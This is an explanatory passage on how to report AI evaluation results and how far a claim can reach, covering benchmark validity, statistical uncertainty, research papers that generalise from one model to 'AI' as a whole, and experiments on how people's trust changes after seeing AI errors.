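# How to report AI evaluation results without claiming too much or too little

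## What an evaluation result is and what it means to draw a claim from it

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under stated conditions to support some conclusion about it. Developers evaluate a model while they build it and again before they release it, and governments, universities and outside firms run their own evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes evaluations of what models can do as "almost ubiquitous", but very uneven in rigor. Shared rules for evaluations are recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on a first draft of such rules until March 2026, and its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

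Most people learn about an evaluation from its result, usually one number and a sentence interpreting it. That interpretation is an inference, but according to *Rigor in AI* (2025), discussions of rigor in the field often treat it as self-evident and overlook how researchers arrive at such claims.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has items, a model, test settings, a method of scoring and, nearly always, a summary number.

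An item is a single question or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls the set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes that others call it a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces modern benchmarks to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the US defense research agency. DARPA had paid for grand promises about translation and object recognition and could not tell whether anyone was making progress, so it set concrete problems, published data for building models, and scored every entry on data that the entrants had not seen.

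The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus the prompts, tools and software around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between the two terms. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. The difference matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent always tests the model and its surrounding software working together.

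Test settings are the model version, prompt, reasoning mode, tools, surrounding software and number of tries used in an evaluation. They can change a score considerably. More reasoning effort generally raises performance, and the International Network warns that two companies serving the same model may deliver materially different capabilities. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model, for instance by rewriting instructions that the model keeps misreading. If the evaluator does little elicitation, a low score partly reflects that lack of effort.

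An answer key, a program, a person or another language model scores the answers, and all of these make mistakes. Anthropic reports that on a test item about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that would have left the user better off, but the item as written counted this as a failure. The evaluator also has to choose how to combine the scores into a summary number, and different choices can give different numbers for the same set of answers. If a model gets five tries at each item, the evaluator can report the average over all tries, the score of the most common answer, or the share of items on which at least one try succeeded.

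### One result, five statements

Suppose an evaluator gives a model, M, 200 multiple-choice questions on tax law. Each has four options, and M gets one try per question and no tools. It answers 72% correctly. Here are five things that someone might write about this invented result:

1. M answered 144 of these 200 questions correctly.
2. M answers about 72% of questions like these correctly.
3. M has a fair knowledge of tax law.
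4. M would get more than a quarter of a tax adviser's cases wrong.
5. AI is not ready for tax work.

The statement about these 200 questions is close to a plain record. It assumes only, beyond the record itself, that the answer key is right and that the settings were what the evaluator believes they were. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the particular questions in the set "benchmark accuracy."

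The phrase "questions like these" covers many questions that were not on the test. NIST calls performance on this wider set "generalized accuracy" and stresses that it needs a different calculation, because the 200 questions are only one possible draw. If they are a random sample, the standard error of the 72% score is the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 66% to 78%, so another model that scored 75% might well be no better.

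That margin covers only the chance variation in which questions were drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require the test data to be independent of the model, a condition that fails if M saw the questions in training. It is also hard to define "like these". When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous benchmark of labelled photographs, by imitating the original method of collection, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. Some benchmarks are deliberately unrepresentative. The makers of an adversarial test set choose items because some model got them wrong, so a 28% error rate on one does not estimate the error rate on ordinary questions.

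The phrase "knowledge of tax law" moves the claim from answers to a skill, which no test observes directly. Keller, Steed and Bergman give the standard example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, where a benchmark measures accuracy at answering math problems but the claim is about mathematical reasoning. Steph Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that open-ended and multiple-choice questions yield different kinds of evidence about geographical knowledge. Many people can't name the capital of Laos when asked, but they may do better if they can choose from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. M's test used the easier, multiple-choice format. If M knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would need to know only about 63% of them to score 72%. Even without guessing, the percentage wouldn't carry over to the skill. *Measurement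 Without Validity* (2026) argues this about five widely used benchmark configurations for agents. A score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has adequately assessed the step from score to capability.

A tax adviser works under conditions that the test left out. Clients forget documents and ask the wrong question, but an adviser can also look things up and ask a colleague, while M had no tools. Real performance might therefore be worse or better than 72%, and the test result doesn't show which. A model can also do well at one task and badly at a similar one. Batalis notes that a model's success at spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that judging real-world capability from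 laboratory tests "remains persistently challenging".

"AI is not ready for tax work" is a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general drawn from tests of particular models. It covers every other model, every other way of running M, and usually some future period, although the evaluator tested only one model, run one way. M may not even have been a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at a given date), and frontier models improve quickly. According to Anthropic, language models went from 40% to more than 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software bugs.

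Evidence can support one of these statements without supporting the next, and separate pieces of good evidence do not automatically form a single argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a developer's benchmark score on questions about supplied texts and a firm's own study of memos that staff had reviewed. Both findings can be sound, yet the firm's study may only replace the benchmark as a guide to the firm's work, without confirming that the benchmark predicted anything.

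### "Can fail", "fails this often" and "cannot"

When reporting poor results, writers often confuse three claims that need different evidence: "the model can fail at this task", "it fails at this rate" and "it cannot do this task".

One confirmed failure is enough to claim that a model can fail. If M misstated a filing deadline once, it can do so under the settings of that run. This is worth knowing where a single error would be serious, but it doesn't show how often M makes that error.

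A claim about how often a model fails needs to state what the failures are a share of. M's 72% could arise because M always gets the same 144 questions right and the other 56 wrong, or because it has a 72% chance of getting each question right. A single run cannot distinguish these cases. They differ in consistency, which means giving the same or logically compatible answers across repeated tries, rewordings or related questions. NIST describes this contrast in real data from two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. Results on word problems about simple tables were steadier from one try at a question to the next, while results on formal logic problems varied more within each question and less between questions.

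Evaluators write "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a question succeeds and "pass^k" for the chance that all of them do. If M has an independent 72% chance of answering a given question correctly on each try, then over three tries it has a 98% chance of being right at least once but only a 37% chance of being right every time. Someone who can check the answers may care about the first figure, but a client who relies on every answer needs the second.

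"Cannot" is the hardest claim to support, because it covers tries that nobody made. Ten failures in ten independent tries don't establish it, since a model with a 26% chance of success on each try would fail all ten about one time in twenty. Even a thousand failures would cover only one prompt and one set of tools. The item may also be at fault. In Anthropic's experience, when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many tries, the task is usually broken. For example, the grader may look for a file in a place the instructions never mentioned.

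Even if many models predict an outcome poorly, the outcome may still be predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tested 160 models on how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using survey data from more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that such results show life outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were also diverse enough, the dataset was large enough, and the survey included the relevant facts about the families.

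### Errors in both directions

Overclaiming is stating that systems can do more than the evidence shows, and underclaiming is stating or implying that they can do less. One writer could claim from a 72% score that AI has mastered tax law, and another could claim from the same score that AI is hopeless at it. Both would have skipped the same steps between the score and the claim.

The errors can enter during the test as well as in the write-up. Weak elicitation hides abilities the model has. If evaluators tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, the score overstates the model's ability, because the prompts fit those questions better than any others. The International Network calls the failure to separate tuning questions from scoring questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Underclaiming isn't a safe default, though it can pass for caution,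 because an office that believes a model cannot do something has no reason to guard against it. The AI researcher Samuel Bowman has collected cases of underclaiming from the research literature.

Whether a claim goes too far depends on its validity, which is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a result. Validity is a property of the claim, so calling a benchmark "valid" is incomplete without saying which claim it supports. For Keller and colleagues, validity depends on the context of the evaluation and the claims as well as on the measuring instrument. For example, models' error rates on ImageNet transfer badly to other collections of pictures, but their ranking holds up well. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet results as evidence about which models are better, but are wary of using them as evidence about how often a model will be wrong on other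 pictures. A reader can thus reject a claim without finding any fault in the test behind it.

### The order of the work

Before running any tests, evaluators should define the scope of the claim, which is the systems, tasks, conditions and period it covers. A scope defined afterwards tends to fit whatever the results were. They should then record the exact model version, the company that served it, the prompts and other settings, the scoring rule and the full logs. Next, they should report the results with counts, tries per item and a margin of uncertainty, and state whether the numbers describe only the tested items or similar items too. They should word the claim last and limit it to what the evidence supports.

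The resulting claim about M might read: "In November 2026 this version of M, with no tools and one try per question, correctly answered 144 of 200 four-option questions on tax law. If the questions are a random sample of the examination they came from, this version's accuracy on the full examination is probably between 66% and 78%." The last task is to keep the claim up to date. When M's developer releases a new version, the claim remains true of the old one, but describing the new one requires another test.

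## How a finding about one model becomes a verdict on AI

Researchers test particular models under particular settings, so any claim about "AI" in general is added afterwards. Sometimes the researchers add it themselves, by writing "language models" in the abstract when the methods section names a single product, and sometimes readers add it, because they hear about one system's mistake and expect the same of others. Most of the evidence below on researchers comes from one large audit of published papers, while the evidence on readers comes from experiments. Some of these experiments show that people trust AI too little once they have seen it fail. Others found too much trust, or didn't measure how much trust the system deserved.

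### What authors write in their abstracts

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) set out to measure how far the claims in research papers reach beyond the models tested. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Of the 112,303 papers they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as answering medical or legal questions, and reported a numerical result.

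Reading that many abstracts by hand was beyond their budget, so they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, do it. For each paper, it recorded, among other things, whether the conclusion was about the tested model or about AI as a class. The two authors also coded a sample of 450 papers independently of each other. Their agreement on whether a conclusion was about AI as a class was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction, although their registered plan had called for an independent third reviewer.

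DeepSeek flagged about 42% of abstracts as drawing class-level conclusions. Compared with the human coding, it missed about a quarter of the abstracts that drew such conclusions and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the others. After correcting for both kinds of error, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate the true share at 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. If that estimate is right, a coder with those error rates would flag about 42%, as DeepSeek did. The estimate also depends on whose labels are treated as correct (50.2% with one author's, 58.6% with the other's), so the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about half."

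The share of abstracts that draw a class-level conclusion is also growing. The odds (the share that draw one divided by the share that don't) rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication. At that rate, a share of 42% one year would become about 47% the next. Among the papers that people had coded, the share also rose, from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026. DeepSeek's error rates were nearly the same in both periods, which also suggests that the growth isn't just a change in how it read later abstracts.

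This doesn't mean that half of all abstracts overreach. The audit gives the same code to a broad conclusion drawn from a single cheap model with a bare prompt and to one drawn from a large panel of frontier models, even though the second might well be justified. The audit also can't show why authors write this way. They may believe that one model stands for the rest, they may be copying the usual style of abstracts, or they may want attention.

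Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example of how a finding about one model can become a claim about AI in general. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a news article then reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot recover the details it leaves out.

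Advocacy groups also make claims about AI in general, often by combining the failures of different systems. Data & Society's *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025), a brief about the use of AI in the US government, describes AI as "error-laden, biased, inaccurate, and dysfunctional". Its examples include AI that advised people to break the law and AI that wrongly flagged people for unemployment insurance fraud. One system's failure at giving advice is poor evidence of how well another detects fraud. A list of failures also doesn't show how often the systems fail, so it can't support a general description of how good they are.

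### How far behind the tested models were

A present-tense claim about AI in general covers the best models available, so it matters whether the models tested were close to them. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models widened by about 4 points with each year of publication.

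The calculation needs a test date, and most papers don't give one. For those, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Part of the difference may come from the assumed dates. The frontier keeps rising, so a later assumed date means a stronger best available model and a wider gap. Assuming that every undated test took place on the day of publication gives a median gap of 14.84 points, while assuming a full year's delay gives 3.83. The headline figure is too high if researchers typically wait much longer than six months between test and publication. But papers that state a test date may also differ from the rest in other ways. In medicine, 28% of papers gave one, compared with 5% in coding, and papers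 that mainly tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gave one more often than papers on other companies' models. The audit does not separate these two explanations.

Another assumption widens the gap. Many papers identify the system they tested only as "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models. The audit's main analysis treats every such mention as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this assumption on 189 papers whose full text named the actual model. It overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. If "ChatGPT" instead means the best model the product offered at the time, the median gap for the whole collection drops to 2.21 points. Under every assumption, the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, but the gap could range from about 2 to 15 points.

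Readers cannot tell from the size of a gap whether a paper's conclusion was wrong. The audit did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, and some failures would no doubt still occur in them.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, although they had expected to. After adjusting for field, year and journal, they estimated that the models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier. The confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so the difference could easily be zero. The result is weakened by DeepSeek's sorting of conclusions into positive and negative, which agreed with the human coding less well than the plan required. Negative papers used models slightly further from the frontier than positive papers did in journals, but slightly closer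 in preprints.

Readers therefore have no grounds for dismissing negative findings as a group on the theory that critics test worse models. But the same lag affects positive and negative findings differently. An older model's success at a task is some evidence that its stronger successors would succeed too, while its failure is much weaker evidence that they would fail.

### What readers infer from one failure

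The audit did not measure what readers of an abstract came to believe. The closest experiments on that question are about government software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, that compared reactions to mistakes by algorithms and by people. One study used a news story about a real case in Arkansas, where the state cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing this job in Kentucky was to get benefits wrong.

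The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Differences of about half a point also appeared in a nationally representative US sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference" and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much more alike than people are. Participants in a later study rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this belief statistically accounted for the effect. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no difference.

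The most useful experiment for anyone who writes up an evaluation changed that belief directly. Some participants read an extra note explaining that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Without the note, participants rated the second algorithm 5.28 and the second person 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. A short statement that systems differ can stop the inference. But the note was strongly worded and nearly told participants the answer, so merely naming the model that failed might have a much smaller effect.

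In another study, the effect disappeared when the second algorithm would only help a person make the final decision. The inference also affected what people planned to do. Parents who read about an algorithm's mistakes said they were less likely to apply for family benefits that an algorithm would calculate than parents who read the same story about a person's mistakes.

These studies show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not that they generalise too much, because nobody measured how often the second system erred. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, since agencies hire different contractors or build their own. That argument is weaker for language models, because two companies' products can run on the same underlying model. Someone who expects those products to share a fault may be right.

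People did make a clear mistake in an older set of experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, based on the students' applications. In the first study, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made their own forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast that was close enough.

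In all five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen it at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster and even though they were giving up money. The experiments tested whether people would keep using the same algorithm, a simple statistical formula, so they are not evidence that people generalize from one system's failure to another system. The Longoni experiment with the extra note suggests that the two reactions are distinct, because telling people that algorithms differ should not have removed a general dislike of algorithms.

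### Judging a model as if it were a person

Language models raise a further problem because the same model can do thousands of unrelated tasks, and a user sees only a few of them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's performance on the tasks they see to predict its performance on others. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, and call the pattern in them the "human generalization function".

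People don't treat every answer as a verdict on the whole model. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change their expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. Mistakes changed expectations more often than correct answers did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes, and the predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question seemed to matter too. People inferred little about a model's ability in chemistry from a correct answer to a basic question about colour, but they were more likely to revise their view after a wrong one.

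Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that this happens because people judge AI by what is hard for humans, so they infer a lot from failures at easy tasks and successes at hard ones. This makes sense for a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus, but AI systems can fail at things that people find easy and still do well overall. In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted participants' expectations in predictable ways and could lead them to make poor choices about using AI. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost trust after answers that looked less like what a human would have said, even though those answers were no more informative about the system's quality than others. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports laboratory evidence that people expect generative AI to choose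 as humans would, and as they themselves would.

In a more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex ones, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

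The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect. A survey measure of what participants expected from AI did differ slightly between the groups. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern clearly. Participants in this experiment could, because the tasks ran in order of difficulty.

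The bids also allow a rough check on whether people overreact to errors. Under the auction rules, someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the same error rates to continue should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids were lower in every group, but they fell by only 6 cents across the groups rather than 20. Participants were cautious from the start and responded weakly to evidence about how good the tool was. The comparison is imperfect because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a low bid may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

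### When lower trust is reasonable

Whether someone should rely on a model depends on how accurate they believe it is and how bad a mistake would be. In Vafa and colleagues' rule, *b* is the probability the user assigns to an answer being right, and relying on a wrong answer is α times as bad as passing up a right one. Relying on the answer is worthwhile when *b* > α(1 − *b*), or equivalently *b* > α/(1 + α). If the two errors are equally bad, the user needs to be more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad, the user needs to be more than 95% confident.

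A false inference is an error in *b*, as when someone reads that one model misdiagnosed patients and lowers their estimate for a different model that nobody has tested on the task. Caution comes from α and requires no mistaken belief. A person can know that a model is right 90% of the time, use it to draft emails, and refuse to let it calculate a drug dose. An experiment that measures only how much people use a system can't distinguish caution from a false inference. The Dietvorst experiments can show an error because participants risked only a bonus on a bad forecast and the model was known to be better.

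The case for broad caution is strongest when failures are hard to predict. Imagine two assistants that each answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a user who needs 95% confidence before relying on an answer unchecked. The first assistant is always right on routine questions, which make up 80% of the total, and right half the time on the rest. A user who can recognise a routine question can rely on this assistant for most of the work. The second makes mistakes with no visible pattern, so the user has to assume a 10% risk each time and check every answer.

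There is evidence that users sometimes see a pattern that isn't there. Vafa and colleagues found that people who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, keep track of football players swapping positions became more confident that it could do so again, but it failed on an almost identical puzzle. The model also correctly identified what Hume thought morality rests on, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong when one had stabbed a man and the other had taken away a child's games.

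The researchers also scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 did best when the threshold for relying on an answer was 50%, but worst when it was 99%, because people expected too much of it. The differences at 99% were tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model), all the models are now old, and a trained predictor estimated the expectations. Still, the error the study found in high-stakes use was too much trust, and more caution would have helped.

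Some arguments for distrust don't depend on accuracy. AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* argues that institutions consistently deploy AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse and concentrate power. Someone who accepts this could reasonably object to a new benefits system even if its model made no errors, so a benchmark score, good or bad, has little bearing on the argument. The argument needs evidence about deployments in general. The institute's examples, from fields such as education, healthcare and immigration, are better evidence that AI has often harmed people than that it consistently does.

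General caution also discourages people from using systems that work, and it doesn't help them tell those systems from the ones that don't. A specific warning can be more useful. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some also received descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular kinds of item. The descriptions improved performance on two tasks, which used reviews and pictures of birds, but made no significant difference on a third, which used satellite images. Evaluators who know where a model tends to fail should therefore say where. If they looked for a pattern in its failures and found none, they should report that too, because it gives readers a reason to check every answer.

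## Deciding how far a result reaches

When authors or readers treat a result about one model as a result about "AI", they make inferences that nobody has written down. An evaluator can guard against this by writing out the intended claim, listing each inference needed to get from the score to that claim, and asking what evidence supports each one. If an inference has no evidence, the evaluator collects some or makes a narrower claim.

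### Validity as an argument

Educational testers have long had the same problem, because an exam samples a few answers and people use the mark to make much larger claims. One influential solution is argument-based validity, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined. To validate a score under this approach, testers set out the argument that leads from the score to an interpretation ("this student can read French") or a use ("the university should admit this student"), and then test the argument's assumptions.

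Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to AI benchmarks in four steps. The evaluator states the intended inference, specifies the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports, then repeats the steps with the narrower version. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, strengthening the others doesn't help, so evaluators should concentrate on the weakest inference.

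Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference. The table applies them to M, the invented model that answered 72% of 200 tax-law questions correctly.

| Inference | What someone might conclude | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | M would score about 72% on new questions from the same source | M has not seen the questions, and they are a large enough random sample |
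| Extrapolation | M would score about 72% on other tax-law benchmarks | Scores hold up across related question sets, and still mean something under other scoring rules |
| Conceptualization | M answers tax-law questions in general about 72% correctly | The questions capture the task and cover its main kinds, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one tested | The tested models are diverse, the dataset is large, and it contains the relevant facts |
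| Decision | A tax office should use M | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

The method works equally well on failures, such as the poor predictions of teenagers' lives in the Fragile Families Challenge. Generalizing that result to similar families is well supported, because the organisers scored the models on unpublished data. Extrapolating it to other people and outcomes is less certain, since another study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with a score of 0.53, against 0.23 for the best result in the challenge. The inference that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable is weaker still, because the dataset had about three times as many variables as families and the survey missed some causes. Researchers found these when they interviewed 40 of the teenagers and their families. One girl, for instance,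 got better grades than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude, more narrowly, that predictions of individual life outcomes from the data typically available are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. This conclusion is still useful to a government considering allocating help by algorithm, and it doesn't depend on how good predictions from better data might be.

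### Different claims need different evidence

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to general-purpose AI. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct.

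Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. If the claim is about other Olympiad problems, the evaluator has measured the right thing and needs to check only that the tested problems cover the relevant material (content validity) and that the result holds in the other settings the claim includes (external validity). If the claim is about linear algebra questions in a textbook, the evaluator also needs evidence that Olympiad scores predict scores on those questions (criterion validity).

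A claim about mathematical reasoning needs construct validity, which is evidence that the test measures the abstract quality, or construct, named in the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues divide this into three checks. The test should reflect the parts of the construct, its scores should agree with other measures of the same construct, and they should not correlate with unrelated things such as memorisation. Their framework also includes consequential validity, which concerns the real-world effects of decisions based on the score.

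Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The paper that introduced it gives good support for claims about questions of that kind, because experts wrote them and experts do much better on them than non-experts. It doesn't show that scores predict results on real graduate examinations. Support for claims about general reasoning is weaker still, because nobody had separated reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorisation. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reports that companies often use GPQA to support inflated claims about reasoning.

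Salaudeen and colleagues don't dismiss such benchmarks, because a test that shows little about reasoning can still support a narrower claim. Sometimes the evidence an evaluator most wants doesn't exist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses this framework to judge tests of whether AI agents could escape human control, but leaves out criterion validity because there is no established measure to compare those tests with.

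### What benchmark papers provide

Benchmark papers often leave out the evidence that these arguments need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A keyword search and a screening by a language model first narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 522. From these, 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

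About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% of the papers presented some evidence of construct validity.

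These gaps can make models look better or worse than they are. Some benchmarks reuse questions from exams that ban calculators, whose examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on those questions wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers. Scores can also be too low, because 21% of the benchmarks required a particular answer format, and a model could lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format.

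Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The benchmark's creators say its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, so a wrong answer may reflect poor reading, poor reasoning or both.

The review is better evidence that these gaps are common than of their exact frequency. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A benchmark may still be good even if its paper doesn't justify it, and later researchers can supply the missing evidence.

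### Whether "reasoning" needs a theory first

The contested definitions point to a harder problem. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) write that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from a loose idea to a test for it. They recommend turning the idea into an explicit concept before designing the test.

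In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) objects that argument-based validity requires evidence for the inference from a score to "reasoning" but offers little help in working out what reasoning is. He prefers the approach Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, in which researchers write down a nomological network before building a test. This network is a theory of how the capability relates to particular tasks and to other capabilities.

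For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence is expected to be unrelated to reasoning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether that score relates to scores for working memory and emotional intelligence as the theory predicts. If models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmarks or the theory would need revision. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature.

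Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network of this kind, so the objection is strong against calling a score "reasoning" without further support. It is much weaker against a claim about accuracy on a well-described set of tasks. An evaluator without a theory of reasoning can still report that accuracy without calling it "reasoning".

It is also unclear whether a theory of human abilities fits language models. In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds cites David Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation in models' scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. Relations that hold in one generation of models may therefore not hold in the next.

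Reynolds agrees that a claim about reasoning needs theoretical support, but adds that such support wouldn't show that a benchmark result holds in practice. Even if a model can reason, a product built on it may search the wrong database, and the people checking its work may miss its mistakes. Reynolds also cites an experiment in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The scores were related to one another much as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism. But on both traits, the questionnaires ranked the models in the opposite order from their behaviour in matched practical tasks.

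### Why two sound studies may not add up

Any set of results fits more than one description. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who imagined that every emerald examined before a certain date was green. Those observations fit the description "green" no better than "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before that date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions imply different colors only for emeralds not examined before that date.

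A benchmark score can fit several descriptions of what a model can do. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the texts needed to answer them. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about supplied texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions lead to different expectations of how the model will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law. More questions of the same kind may not show which description is right. The evaluator needs a test on which they predict different results, such as one where the model has to find the texts itself.

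Reynolds uses the word "projectibility" for whether the evidence justifies extending a result to particular cases that nobody has observed. It belongs to one specific extension, so a result can be projectible to more questions of the same kind and not to a law firm's work. Most practical claims need several extensions in a row, often with evidence from different organisations, and Reynolds states the resulting problem as a non-composition principle:

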